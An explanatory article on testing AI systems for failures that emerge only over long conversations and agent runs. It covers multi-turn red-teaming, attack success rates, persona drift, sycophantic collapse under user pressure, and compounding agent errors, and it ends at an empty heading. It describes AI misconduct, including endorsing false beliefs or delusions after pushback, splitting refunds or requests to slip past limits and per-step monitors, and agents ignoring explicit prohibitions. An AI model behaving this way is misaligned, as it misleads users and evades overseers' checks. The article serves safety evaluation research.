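# Finding AI failures that appear only in long conversations and long agent runs

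## What is a failure that appears only over many steps?

A language model is a program that continues a given text. Companies train these models on very large collections of writing, then train them further to behave as helpful assistants, producing chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An agent is a language model that can use tools to search files, run code, send email or make payments, and it works through a task by using one tool after another. Developers and outside researchers test these systems for behaviour that could hurt people. In the quickest test, a tester sends one message and examines the reply.

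That test misses some failures. A chatbot may respond sensibly to a strange belief at first and endorse it sixty messages later. A model may refuse a request made outright but grant it when it is split into smaller requests. An agent may misread a file early in a task and, as a result, delete the wrong records a hundred actions later. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of agent safety, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that a minor early error can cascade into high-impact actions, and they want testers to examine the course of a run as well as its final output.

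### What the model reads at each turn

A chat model keeps no memory between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, describes the interface as "stateless", meaning that the programmer sends the whole conversation every time and the model works from that text alone. OpenAI's *Conversation state* uses the same word. Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers, but this changes only who holds the text. OpenAI still bills all the earlier input again with each new message.

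The earlier replies don't have to be the model's own. According to Anthropic's guide, a programmer can insert assistant messages that Claude never wrote, so testers can give a model a forged conversation history and start from there.

Agents work the same way, except that the accumulated text also includes tool results. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything itself. It writes a structured request, the surrounding software carries it out, and the software then sends the model a new message containing the original conversation, the request and the result. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in. Near that limit, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the software replaces older messages with a summary, so an agent late in a long task may be working from a summary that leaves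 out specific early instructions.

Some notation makes the rest easier to state. A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. Call the message in turn t x_t and the reply y_t. The history H_t is everything before that turn:

H_t = (x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, …, x_(t−1), y_(t−1))

The model reads H_t and x_t and then samples its reply y_t from a probability distribution, so the same history can lead to different replies. In an agent run, the unit is a step, which consists of one action a_t, such as a tool call, and its result o_t. Anthropic's agent documentation calls this a turn, which can be confusing. The agent's history is its task followed by all earlier actions and results. A trajectory, written τ, is the complete sequence of turns or steps.

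A judge J, which can be a person, a program or another model, reads a trajectory τ and returns J(τ) = 1 for a failure and J(τ) = 0 for a pass. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), work done at Google DeepMind, uses almost the same setup, with a scoring rule that maps all the user's messages and all the model's replies together to 0 or 1.

### Three kinds of late failure

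Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gets a dose wrong once in every 200 answers, whatever came before. A customer with one question will almost certainly get a correct answer. A carer who asks forty questions in one conversation has about an 18% chance of getting at least one wrong dose, since 1 − (1 − 0.005)^40 ≈ 0.18. The longer conversation gives the error more chances to occur without making any single answer less reliable. This is a chance failure, and a single-turn test can catch it. If testers ask a thousand dosage questions, each in a new conversation, about five answers will be wrong, and the chance of seeing no errors is below 1%.

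A history-dependent failure is one that depends on what happened earlier in the conversation. Suppose a pupil asks a tutoring bot whether 91 is prime, and the bot correctly answers that it is 7 × 13. The pupil objects that the teacher said otherwise. The bot repeats its answer, the pupil grows upset, and in the fifth turn the bot apologises and agrees that 91 is prime. In new conversations, the bot might answer the same question correctly ten thousand times in a row. Sending the pupil's fifth message by itself would not reveal the failure either, because the message makes no sense without the earlier turns. Huang and colleagues test for a similar failure, in which the target model says it made a mistake although its earlier answers were correct. This cannot happen in the first turn, when there is no earlier answer to take back.

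In the remaining kind, called a cumulative failure, no single reply is bad. Suppose a shop lets its support agent refund up to $100 without a manager's approval. A customer wants $900 back, and the agent issues nine refunds of $100. A reviewer who saw any one of those refunds alone would find it in order. A single-turn test would miss the problem because the agent handles a $100 request properly and may well send a request for $900 at once to the manager. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) formally defines this failure as a run in which every action a_t is safe given its immediate context, but the run as a whole violates a safety rule. The paper's standard case is an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company.

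The ninth refund is plainly unacceptable to anyone who knows about the other eight, but a judge who reads the steps one by one will miss a cumulative failure like this. Many safety monitors work that way. According to *PASTABench* (2026), existing monitors for agents typically process each decision independently and so struggle with risks that it calls cumulative.

Dhodapkar and Pishori tested a language model that judged each action with no memory of earlier ones. It caught 52.6% of the runs that ended in a violation and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe ones. When it was also shown the three most recent actions, it still caught only 57.9% and wrongly flagged 47.1%. A simple monitor that kept a running record of what data the agent had touched and which tools it had used caught 94.7% and wrongly flagged 11.8%. The test set held only 72 runs, and the monitor sorted actions with the same procedure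 that had produced the labels, so part of its lead comes from the test's design. The labels were also based on which tool the agent used, so they did not reflect whether private data had been removed from an email before it was sent. Judging each action alone is plausibly a weak method, but these results don't firmly establish how weak.

The differences also show up in a line of arithmetic. Let p_t be the probability that reply y_t is a failure in its own right, given that no earlier reply was. The probability of at least one such failure in n turns is

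1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

A chance failure has the same p_t at every turn, so a single-turn test measures p_t directly as p_1. A history-dependent failure has a p_1 at or near zero, and its p_t rises in later turns because of how models use their context. In a cumulative failure, every p_t can be zero while J(τ) is still 1, so the formula does not account for it.

Real transcripts are harder to classify than the pharmacy and tutoring bot examples. Part of *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses real ChatGPT conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply breaks no rules but a later one does. We can't tell from that pattern alone which kind of failure occurred. The earlier turns may have made the model more likely to break the rule, or the later question may have been harder and would have caused the same failure as an opening message.

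To tell these apart, testers have to run the case again without the conversation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *TurnFlow*. They took scenarios that a model failed consistently over several turns, which largely rules out bad luck, and put all the user's facts, constraints and the final question into one prompt. A substantial share of the consistent failures became consistent passes, while scenarios that the models had passed before mostly stayed passed. In one scenario, a beginner wants a spreadsheet to track stock, then asks for barcode scanning, a link to the shop's tills, live synchronisation between branches, automated ordering and demand forecasting. The beginner finally asks for a timeline to build it all in a couple of months. The right answer is that this has become a large software project and the timeline will not work, but the model they show noticed the growing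 complexity and wrote the plan anyway.

Across nine models, the average pass rate was about 25% on scenarios of this type and 87% to 96% on scenarios that mainly required keeping track of stated constraints, so forgetting is a poor explanation for the failures. The spreadsheet case also fits two of the kinds above, since each request is reasonable by itself and the bad reply comes only after the requests build up. These models would often have passed a single-turn test that contained every relevant fact.

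### How a test is set up

A test over many turns has three parts: the target model, which is being tested; an automated attacker or simulated user, which writes the user's messages; and a judge. An automated attacker is a model that tries to bring out a failure, while a simulated user is a model that plays an ordinary or vulnerable person without trying to cause a failure. At each turn t, the attacker or simulated user reads the conversation so far and writes x_t, and the target model replies with y_t. The exchange continues until it reaches a turn limit or some other stopping point, and then the judge gives its verdict.

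The parts can be designed in very different ways. In Chen and colleagues' simulated user, a language model interprets the target's last reply, fixed rules pick the user's next move (supplying a missing fact, correcting an error or pressing harder), and a language model puts that move into words. For judging, a model extracts the relevant evidence from the final reply only, and ordinary code applies the pass criteria. This suits a test of whether the last decision was right, but it would miss a harmful reply earlier in a conversation that ended well.

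In tests of agents, a simulated workplace usually takes over much of the user's role. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran 40 office and technical tasks in a mock environment containing files of varying sensitivity. Their 357 runs averaged about eight steps, which is short for an agent. Some tests have no attacker. In *HINTBench* (2026), the instructions are harmless, the tools work correctly, and nothing in the environment is hostile. The judge reads a completed run, labels it safe or unsafe, and marks each risky step with its type. Mistakes that don't affect safety don't count.

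Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and automated red-teaming began with single prompts. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had one model write half a million opening questions for a DeepMind chatbot, and a trained classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive. They also let some exchanges continue and found kinds of offensive replies that did not occur in the first turn. People who tested by hand were already holding longer conversations. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) draws on 38,961 multi-turn dialogues from Anthropic's early manual red-teaming. As late as 2024, the vast majority of automated studies still looked at only one turn, according to *Exploring Straightforward Conversational Red-Teaming* (2024).

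### Attack success rate

Testers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of test goals for which the judge finds that the target model failed. A goal is something the tester tries to get the model to do, such as endorse a particular false belief, and an attempt is one conversation aimed at that goal. With N goals, and J_i = 1 when the judge finds a failure on goal i and 0 otherwise, the rate is (J_1 + … + J_N) / N.

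The name "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks, but the figure normally counts goals, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). Usage varies, though, and *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) gives the share of attempts as the typical meaning. If testers hold ten conversations for each of 100 goals and 200 of the 1,000 conversations end in failure, the rate by attempts is 20%. The rate by goals is the share of goals for which at least one conversation failed. It is 20% if the same 20 goals failed every time and 90% if the failures are spread over 90 goals.

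More attempts also raise the rate without any change in the model. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. This is the pharmacy calculation with conversations in place of turns. At p = 0.01 and K = 392, the result is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues take the 392 from a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% with the best of 392 replies per goal, while its rival scored 31% with only one reply per goal. They also sent plain harmful requests, with no attack technique, to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that when a success must be repeated to count, the rate can fall sharply as the requirement rises from one to ten, because lucky successes no longer count.

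The judge's mistakes also affect the measured failure rate. On average, the measured rate equals the judge's detection rate times the true rate, plus its false-alarm rate times one minus the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two models both truly fail on half the goals and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge's errors are more often false alarms on the first model and more often misses on the second, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

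## Why does a model behave differently late in a conversation?

A language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed while people use it. The same model writes the first reply and the fortieth, and only the text it reads has changed. So if bad replies become more likely as a conversation goes on, something in the history must be the cause. Researchers have mostly suspected the model's own earlier replies, a weakening of the assistant character it learned in training, and pressure from a user who wants agreement. The evidence is considerably stronger for some of these than for others.

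### The model's own replies become its input

The conversation history includes the model's own guesses and mistakes. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models perform in conversation on ordinary, harmless tasks with no attacker. They took about a hundred problems for each of six tasks, such as writing a Python function, querying a database or solving a school maths problem, and cut each problem into short pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn.

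In one of the problems, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the piecewise version, the user first asks how long the boy needs to get ready, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours. The right answer is five, but by the time the user mentions the melting, the three-hour solution is already part of the text the model has to continue.

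Laban and colleagues ran every problem in three forms: the original instruction in one message, the instruction split into pieces and given as a bullet list in one message, and the same pieces spread over a conversation. They tried fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, then among the strongest available. Scores on the bullet list averaged 95% of the scores on the original, so rewording the problems did little harm. Spreading the pieces over a conversation cut scores by 39% on average. GPT-4.1 wrote a correct database query 93% of the time from the original, 87% from the bullet list and 46% in conversation.

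Length doesn't explain the drop in performance. Most of the conversations fit within 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and in a smaller experiment two OpenAI models did much worse when the problem was split into only two pieces.

The models also became less consistent in conversation. Laban and colleagues ran each problem ten times in a single turn and ten times as a conversation, then compared each model's best runs with its worst. In conversation, the best runs were only about 16% worse, but the gap between the best and worst runs on the same problem more than doubled, to around 50 points out of 100. Setting the models' randomness to zero narrowed the gap in single-turn tests, but a gap of about 30 points remained in conversation because a small difference in an early reply affects all the later ones.

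Laban and colleagues found in their transcripts that models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own wrong draft. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational, since the models that guessed early might have failed anyway. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the same drop in performance to a mismatch over what the user intends. One variant of the original experiment suggests that the earlier exchanges contribute to the drop. The user ended the conversation by restating every piece in a single message, which gave the model all the information in the single-turn test. Scores improved but stayed below the single-turn level.

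The effect of a model's earlier replies can be tested directly by changing only those replies. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using the same piecewise problems and five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, the older GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and the small open model Qwen3-14B. They kept the user's recorded messages, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again. Across 2,973 trajectories, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from .550 to .577, a gain of .027 (95% confidence interval .013 to .041).

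On average, a model's earlier replies harm its performance slightly. The five models lost between .137 and .224 when the problems came in pieces, or about .19 on average, and deleting their own replies recovered roughly a seventh of that loss. The edit is crude because it also deletes whatever was useful in those replies. DeepSeek V3.2 did clearly worse without its history (−.149). Across models, performance improved by .223 on tasks that involve calling software tools but fell by .133 on programming, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping. On the tasks graded pass or fail, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

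Replacing long replies with one word also shortens the history, so Li and colleagues tested whether that caused the gain. They repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. On the 264 trajectories where they could compare all the versions, the short replacement raised scores by .069 and the full-length one by .068. The gain therefore came from removing the content of the replies, and apparently not from shortening the history.

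Li and colleagues then used a procedure they call Turn Surgery on 237 trajectories in which a model had done clearly worse in conversation than with the full instruction. They replaced one earlier reply at a time with "Acknowledged", replayed the user's remaining messages, let the model write all its later replies again, and scored the last one. In 151 of the 237 trajectories (63.7%), at least one edit improved the result. Averaged over trajectories, about 32% of edits improved the result, 58% made no difference and 11% made it worse.

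The 63.7% figure may overstate how often the edits helped, because it counts a trajectory if any of its roughly six edits helped. Counting the best of many attempts inflates attack success rates in the same way. On the pass/fail tasks, every chosen trajectory had already failed, so an edit could only help or do nothing. When Li and colleagues ran 60 of the edits with the largest effects three times each, only 43 gave the same kind of result every time. Some of these trajectories would probably have improved if rerun without an edit.

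The more useful finding for testers seems to be that a reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no correlation (−.005) with how much removing it changed. A tester who looks only at the last few replies before a failure can easily miss the one that mattered.

This is causal evidence, since the experimenters changed the replies and held the user's messages constant. Keeping the messages constant also limits the evidence, because a real user would have written different messages after receiving different replies. The models range from small open ones to recent commercial ones, but none is among the strongest available at the end of 2026.

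Earlier replies in a conversation can lower the quality of a model's answer even when the model didn't write them and the new question doesn't depend on them. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conversations of up to eight turns that end in a self-contained question, with GPT-4 writing all the earlier assistant replies. A judge model compared each model's final reply with its reply to the same question asked alone. If the history neither helped nor hurt, the final reply would win half of these comparisons. It won 40% for GPT-5 Chat, 42% for GPT-4.1, 48% for GPT-5.2 and 53% for the small Qwen 3 8B.

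Training is probably part of the cause, since developers of open models train them mainly on single exchanges. Graf and colleagues further trained a 7-billion-parameter open model, Olmo 3, on 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations, and its win rate against its own single-turn replies rose from 30% to 43%. Its scores on tests of knowledge and instruction following fell by about five points each. When they instead added the conversations at a later stage of training, those scores held up, but the gain in win rate was smaller.

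### Drift away from the assistant character

All of that evidence concerns right and wrong answers to ordinary tasks. When a model's late replies turn strange or harmful, researchers tend to explain the change as persona drift. After its initial training on vast amounts of text, a model can continue a story in the voice of almost any character. Anthropic describes the later stage of training as selecting one of these characters, the helpful assistant, for the model to play. If training ties the model only loosely to that character, a conversation might pull it towards another.

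Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant character inside three open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Lu and colleagues drew up 275 roles, among them consultant, jester, oracle and ghost, with five prompts for each. They put the same 240 questions to the model under every prompt, which gives 1,200 answers per role, and used another model to filter out answers that didn't really take on the role. Averaging the activations over the remaining answers gives one vector a_r for each role r. They also had the model answer the same questions as itself, which gives a default vector a_0. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default and the average role:

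v = a_0 − (a_1 + a_2 + … + a_R) / R

Here R is the number of roles that survived the filter. A reply's position on the axis is the projection ⟨h, v⟩, where h is the reply's average activation. The projection multiplies h and v entry by entry and adds up the products. A high value means the model's internal state resembles its ordinary assistant state.

The axis doesn't seem to be an artefact of how it was computed. When Lu and colleagues used a standard statistical method to find the direction along which the role vectors differ most, they got nearly the same direction in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and ghosts, bards and hermits at the other. When they pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models more readily claimed human names, birthplaces and years of professional experience, and at the extreme some wrote mystical prose. These interventions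 show that the direction causally controls how firmly the model stays in its default role.

Lu and colleagues studied what moves a model along the axis in ordinary use by having three stronger models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. The target models stayed close to their usual state throughout coding and writing help, but moved far towards the other end of the axis in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about the nature of AI. All three target models did this, whichever model played the user.

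In Lu and colleagues' analysis, a reply's position on the axis seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written. This only partly supports the idea, implied by the word "drift", that a model slides a little further with each turn. The content of the latest user message accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply landed on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. Requests for a bounded task, a technical explanation or an edit kept models in the assistant role, while emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience and requests for a particular literary voice took them out of it.

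A user's messages can also move a model back toward its usual assistant behavior. In one test, a role-play prompt cast Qwen as a dealer in inside information, and the model answered a series of unethical questions in character. After the user asked a few ordinary how-to questions, its activations returned to the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. Conversations may therefore drift largely because users' messages become more personal or more insistent. The analysis can't fully separate the user's influence from the model's, since what a user writes at turn 12 depends on what the model wrote at turn 11.

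Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether leaving the assistant role makes harm more likely. In the first turn the model took on one of the 275 roles and answered a harmless question, and in the second it received one of 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. First replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Distance wasn't the only factor, since the model complied more as a demon than as an angel, although the two roles lay about equally far out.

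They then intervened with activation capping, which sets a floor under the projection:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The threshold τ is the lowest projection allowed, and v has length one. If a reply's projection is at or above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If τ is 2 and the projection is −1, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the projection to 2. Lu and colleagues applied this at every token in a band of middle-to-late layers, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama, with τ close to the typical projection of ordinary assistant replies.

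Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 role-play prompts designed to get harmful answers, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Anthropic's summary of the work gives the reduction as roughly 50%. The result comes from the best of many settings the researchers tried, and each prompt consisted of a role and a single question, so it doesn't measure drift over a long conversation. To examine drift, the researchers replayed three longer conversations with the same user messages and capping switched on. The models had originally come to encourage a delusion, a user's isolation and suicidal thoughts, but with capping they gave measured replies or suggested that the user turn to other people.

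Lu and colleagues showed that the axis causally controls role-playing and that holding a model near the assistant end reduces harm from role-play prompts. The weakest part of the argument is that drift explains harm in long, natural conversations, because the evidence is a correlation over two turns and only three conversations. They also note that none of their models was a frontier model, meaning one of the strongest of its day, and that none was run as a reasoning model, which writes out long private working before it replies. Computing the axis requires access to a model's activations, so only the companies themselves can do it for closed models like Claude and ChatGPT.

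### Pressure to agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 everyday scenarios of five turns each. In one kind of scenario, a team lead wants a complaint saying, without evidence, that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A simulated user follows a plan but adapts to the replies, and a judge model scores the whole conversation. Failure rates ranged from 26% of scenarios for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6-Astra failed in 27% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 49%.

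For each failure, the judge quoted the sentence that showed it most clearly. The first reply contained 6% of those sentences, and the second to fifth replies contained 17%, 20%, 26% and 31%. Of all the conversations, including those without a failure, about 3 in 100 had their clearest failure in the first reply and 14 in 100 had it in the fifth.

Two features of the test make it hard to attribute this pattern to time. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that the clearest sentence isn't necessarily the first bad one, so failures may begin earlier than the figures suggest. The user's plan also increases the pressure over the five messages, so the fifth reply faces more of it than the first. The most common failure, giving up a sound position under pressure, can hardly occur before there is any pressure, and only 2% of those failures came in the first reply.

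When a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation) told the models to put accuracy first, GPT-6-Astra's failure rate fell from 27% to 3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 64% to 7%. The remaining failures were just as concentrated in the late replies as before. The prompt also raised GPT-6-Astra's rate of cold or dismissive replies from 1% to 16% in a separate set of scenarios about emotional support.

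Longer conversations help to separate the effect of time from the effect of pressure. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a model play a stubborn, mistaken user who argued for up to 25 turns and had to make a new argument each turn. They used 100 questions that rest on a false assumption, such as that stoplights sense the weight of cars. They stopped a conversation once the target model asserted the falsehood in its own voice, which they call a collapse. GPT-5.6 Terra had collapsed in 25% of conversations after five turns and in 65% after 25 turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro's collapse rate rose from 51% to 97% over the same turns.

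These are running totals, which would climb even if every turn carried the same risk, as with the pharmacy chatbot. A better question is how many of the conversations still holding at the start of each stretch collapsed during it, and this follows from the published totals:

| Model tested by Tang and colleagues | Turns 1–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–20 | Turns 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
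| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 86% | 43% | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 52% | 38% | 33% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 34% | 21% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 27% | 15% | 11% | 17% |

The first column includes between two and eight conversations per model in which the first answer was wrong, and the last columns for Gemini rest on fewer than ten conversations. Even so, the risk is lower after turn ten than before it for all four models. Perhaps the models don't get weaker as the argument continues, and a longer conversation simply gives the user more tries. Or the shakiest answers may collapse first, leaving the questions on which the model is surest, which would hide a growing weakness in the rest. The totals fit both explanations. Either way, a test that stopped at five turns would have missed more than half of GPT-5.6 Terra's eventual collapses.

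Forgetting the right answer explains only some of these collapses. Three of the four commercial models show some of their private reasoning, and Tang and colleagues checked whether the correct fact still appeared there at the moment of collapse. It did in 83% of the cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in half for Claude Sonnet 5. The model's position also weakened on 44% of the turns in which the user appealed to emotion, against 22% for plain pushback. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so that comparison is correlational. It fits Lu and colleagues' finding that emotional messages pull models out of the assistant role, but neither experiment measured both effects.

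Other experiments test the format itself by comparing one message with several on the same kind of question. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), models answering medical questions gave sycophantic answers in 7.0% of multi-turn trials and 2.5% of single-turn trials. Four of the five models followed this pattern, while GPT-OSS-120B stayed below 1% in both formats. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a similar result for three models on multiple-choice questions they had shown they could answer. Pressing a wrong opinion over several rounds changed more of their answers than stating it once.

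The effect can also reverse. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports that when models answered questions about images, pressure over several turns made their reasoning less sycophantic than pressure in a single message. This held for every set of questions except one, which used pathology images. For Grok-4.2-Reasoning, the odds of giving way were about 41 times higher under single-message pressure.

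One possible reason is that a model's earlier answers stay in its history, and it tends to continue from them. Laban and colleagues saw this tendency cause errors when models kept to a wrong first draft. The users in their conversations mostly supplied new facts and didn't argue, while in a sycophancy test the user keeps objecting to the model's earlier answer. A model's earlier replies can therefore hold it to a right answer or a wrong one, depending on what it wrote first and how hard the user pushes. A tester who runs only long conversations may also miss models that give in at the first objection.

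## How do an agent's errors build up over hundreds of steps?

In a conversation, the user's messages can pull a model off course. An agent may take hundreds of steps without hearing from a user at all, and each action starts from the files, data and messages that its earlier actions left behind. The simplest estimate of how such a run ends assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one bad step ruins everything. A run of T steps then succeeds with probability

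p^T

By this formula, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 200-step task about 13% of the time, since 0.99^200 ≈ 0.13. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of compounding to explain why agents that are reliable on short tasks fail almost every time on long ones.

The formula leaves no room for repairs. A programming agent that misspells a function's name gets an error message, reads it and corrects the spelling. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do damage, its chance of success becomes

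[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]^T

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 and recovers from an error with probability r = 0.9, only one step in a thousand leaves lasting damage, and a 200-step run succeeds about 82% of the time. An agent can therefore become far more reliable on long tasks by recovering from more of its mistakes, even if it makes just as many.

### After the first mistake

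An agent is more likely to make a mistake right after another mistake. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs on programming, computer-use and bioinformatics tasks. Every step in the programming and computer-use runs was labeled correct or incorrect. In programming, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

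When errors cluster, more runs finish without any. If the programming rates held throughout a run, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong. If those errors were scattered at random, a 28-step run (the average length of the programming runs) would have about a 25% chance of containing none. When errors follow one another as they did in these runs, the chance is 0.97^28, or about 43%. The same number of errors then falls on fewer runs, so each affected run has more of them on average.

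Rahman and colleagues conclude that one wrong step makes the next more likely to be wrong, but their labels can't quite establish this because they pooled runs from several models on tasks of varying difficulty. A weak model on a hard task will make many errors at every stage, so errors would cluster in its runs even if none caused another. More direct support comes from a judge model that classified each mistake as new or as a consequence of an earlier one. New errors fell from 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Two judge models agreed only fairly well on this classification, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

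In the same runs, agents still solved the task 30.5% of the time after a first mistake, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of work. Programming agents overlooked their own mistake in 76% of cases yet solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message exposed the damage. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something had gone wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time, because nothing in their environment confirmed whether a fix had worked. If these success rates are used as r in the formula above, a 200-step run with 99% reliable steps has a 57% chance of success in programming and a 20% chance in computer use. These estimates are rough because the rates describe whole runs, not single errors.

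In about 43% of the failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. In 84.1% of the failed programming and computer-use runs, the last step was correct on its own, so the end of a run was a poor place to look for the error. Even strong judge models rarely found the step where a run first went wrong.

### Where agents break as tasks get longer

To learn how task length affects an agent, a tester has to separate long tasks from slow agents. An agent that takes fifty actions to do something simple has failed at a short task, so Wang and colleagues measure a task by its intrinsic horizon, the smallest number of actions a perfect agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of eight. Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens tasks either by inserting steps that no agent can skip, such as further permission checks in an operating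 system, or by joining several independent tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 trajectories from websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

In all four settings, success held steady or declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. Success collapsed after only a few extensions for web agents and declined steeply from the start for robot agents, while operating-system and database agents kept up moderate success for longer. If every step carried the same risk, as p^T assumes, each added stretch of work would cut success by the same proportion, and the largest falls would come early. A plateau followed by a collapse suggests instead that each step becomes riskier as the task grows. The pattern could also come partly from the scale of the graphs, which count joined or inserted subtasks, not individual actions.

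Wang and colleagues also had a judge model classify the failures into seven types. Planning errors were prominent, and so were two ways of losing information. In one, the software has dropped or summarised the early part of the history. In the other, which the researchers call catastrophic forgetting, the instruction is still in the history but the model ignores it. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments part of a database, and during a later clean-up the agent proposes to delete an index there. Unnoticed errors can also spread. For example, an agent builds an intermediate table but fails to filter out deleted records, and every later analysis that uses the table comes out too high.

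The classification is less certain than its headline agreement score suggests. The judge model agreed closely with one human annotator on 40 failed runs (a kappa of 0.84), but two human experts who labelled 40 runs agreed less with each other (0.61). A judge can't be much more trustworthy than the human labels used to check it. The main success curves come from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

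### A breaking point that keeps moving

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, where agents get plenty of feedback.

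Restated in hours, the p^T formula assumes that a model runs the same risk of failing in each hour's worth of work. A model with a 27-hour horizon would then have a success rate of 0.5^(t/27) on a task of t hours, or about 81% for 8 hours and 8% for 100 hours. Real tasks don't fit this assumption. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI barely changes between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Under a constant risk, a model that succeeded on 95% of the two-minute tasks would succeed on only 46% of the thirty-minute ones. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much easier step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

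The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as individual people differ from one another. With an error of that size, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

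Benchmark tasks may also be tidier than ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison depends on converting one measure into another, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but a gap that large would be hard to explain by conversion alone.

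As agents become able to complete longer tasks, a fixed-length test that caught failures in 2025 may end well before a 2026 agent reaches the part of the task where it starts to fail. An agent that keeps working for longer also has more time to do harm than one that gives up after an hour.

### Drifting from the assigned goal

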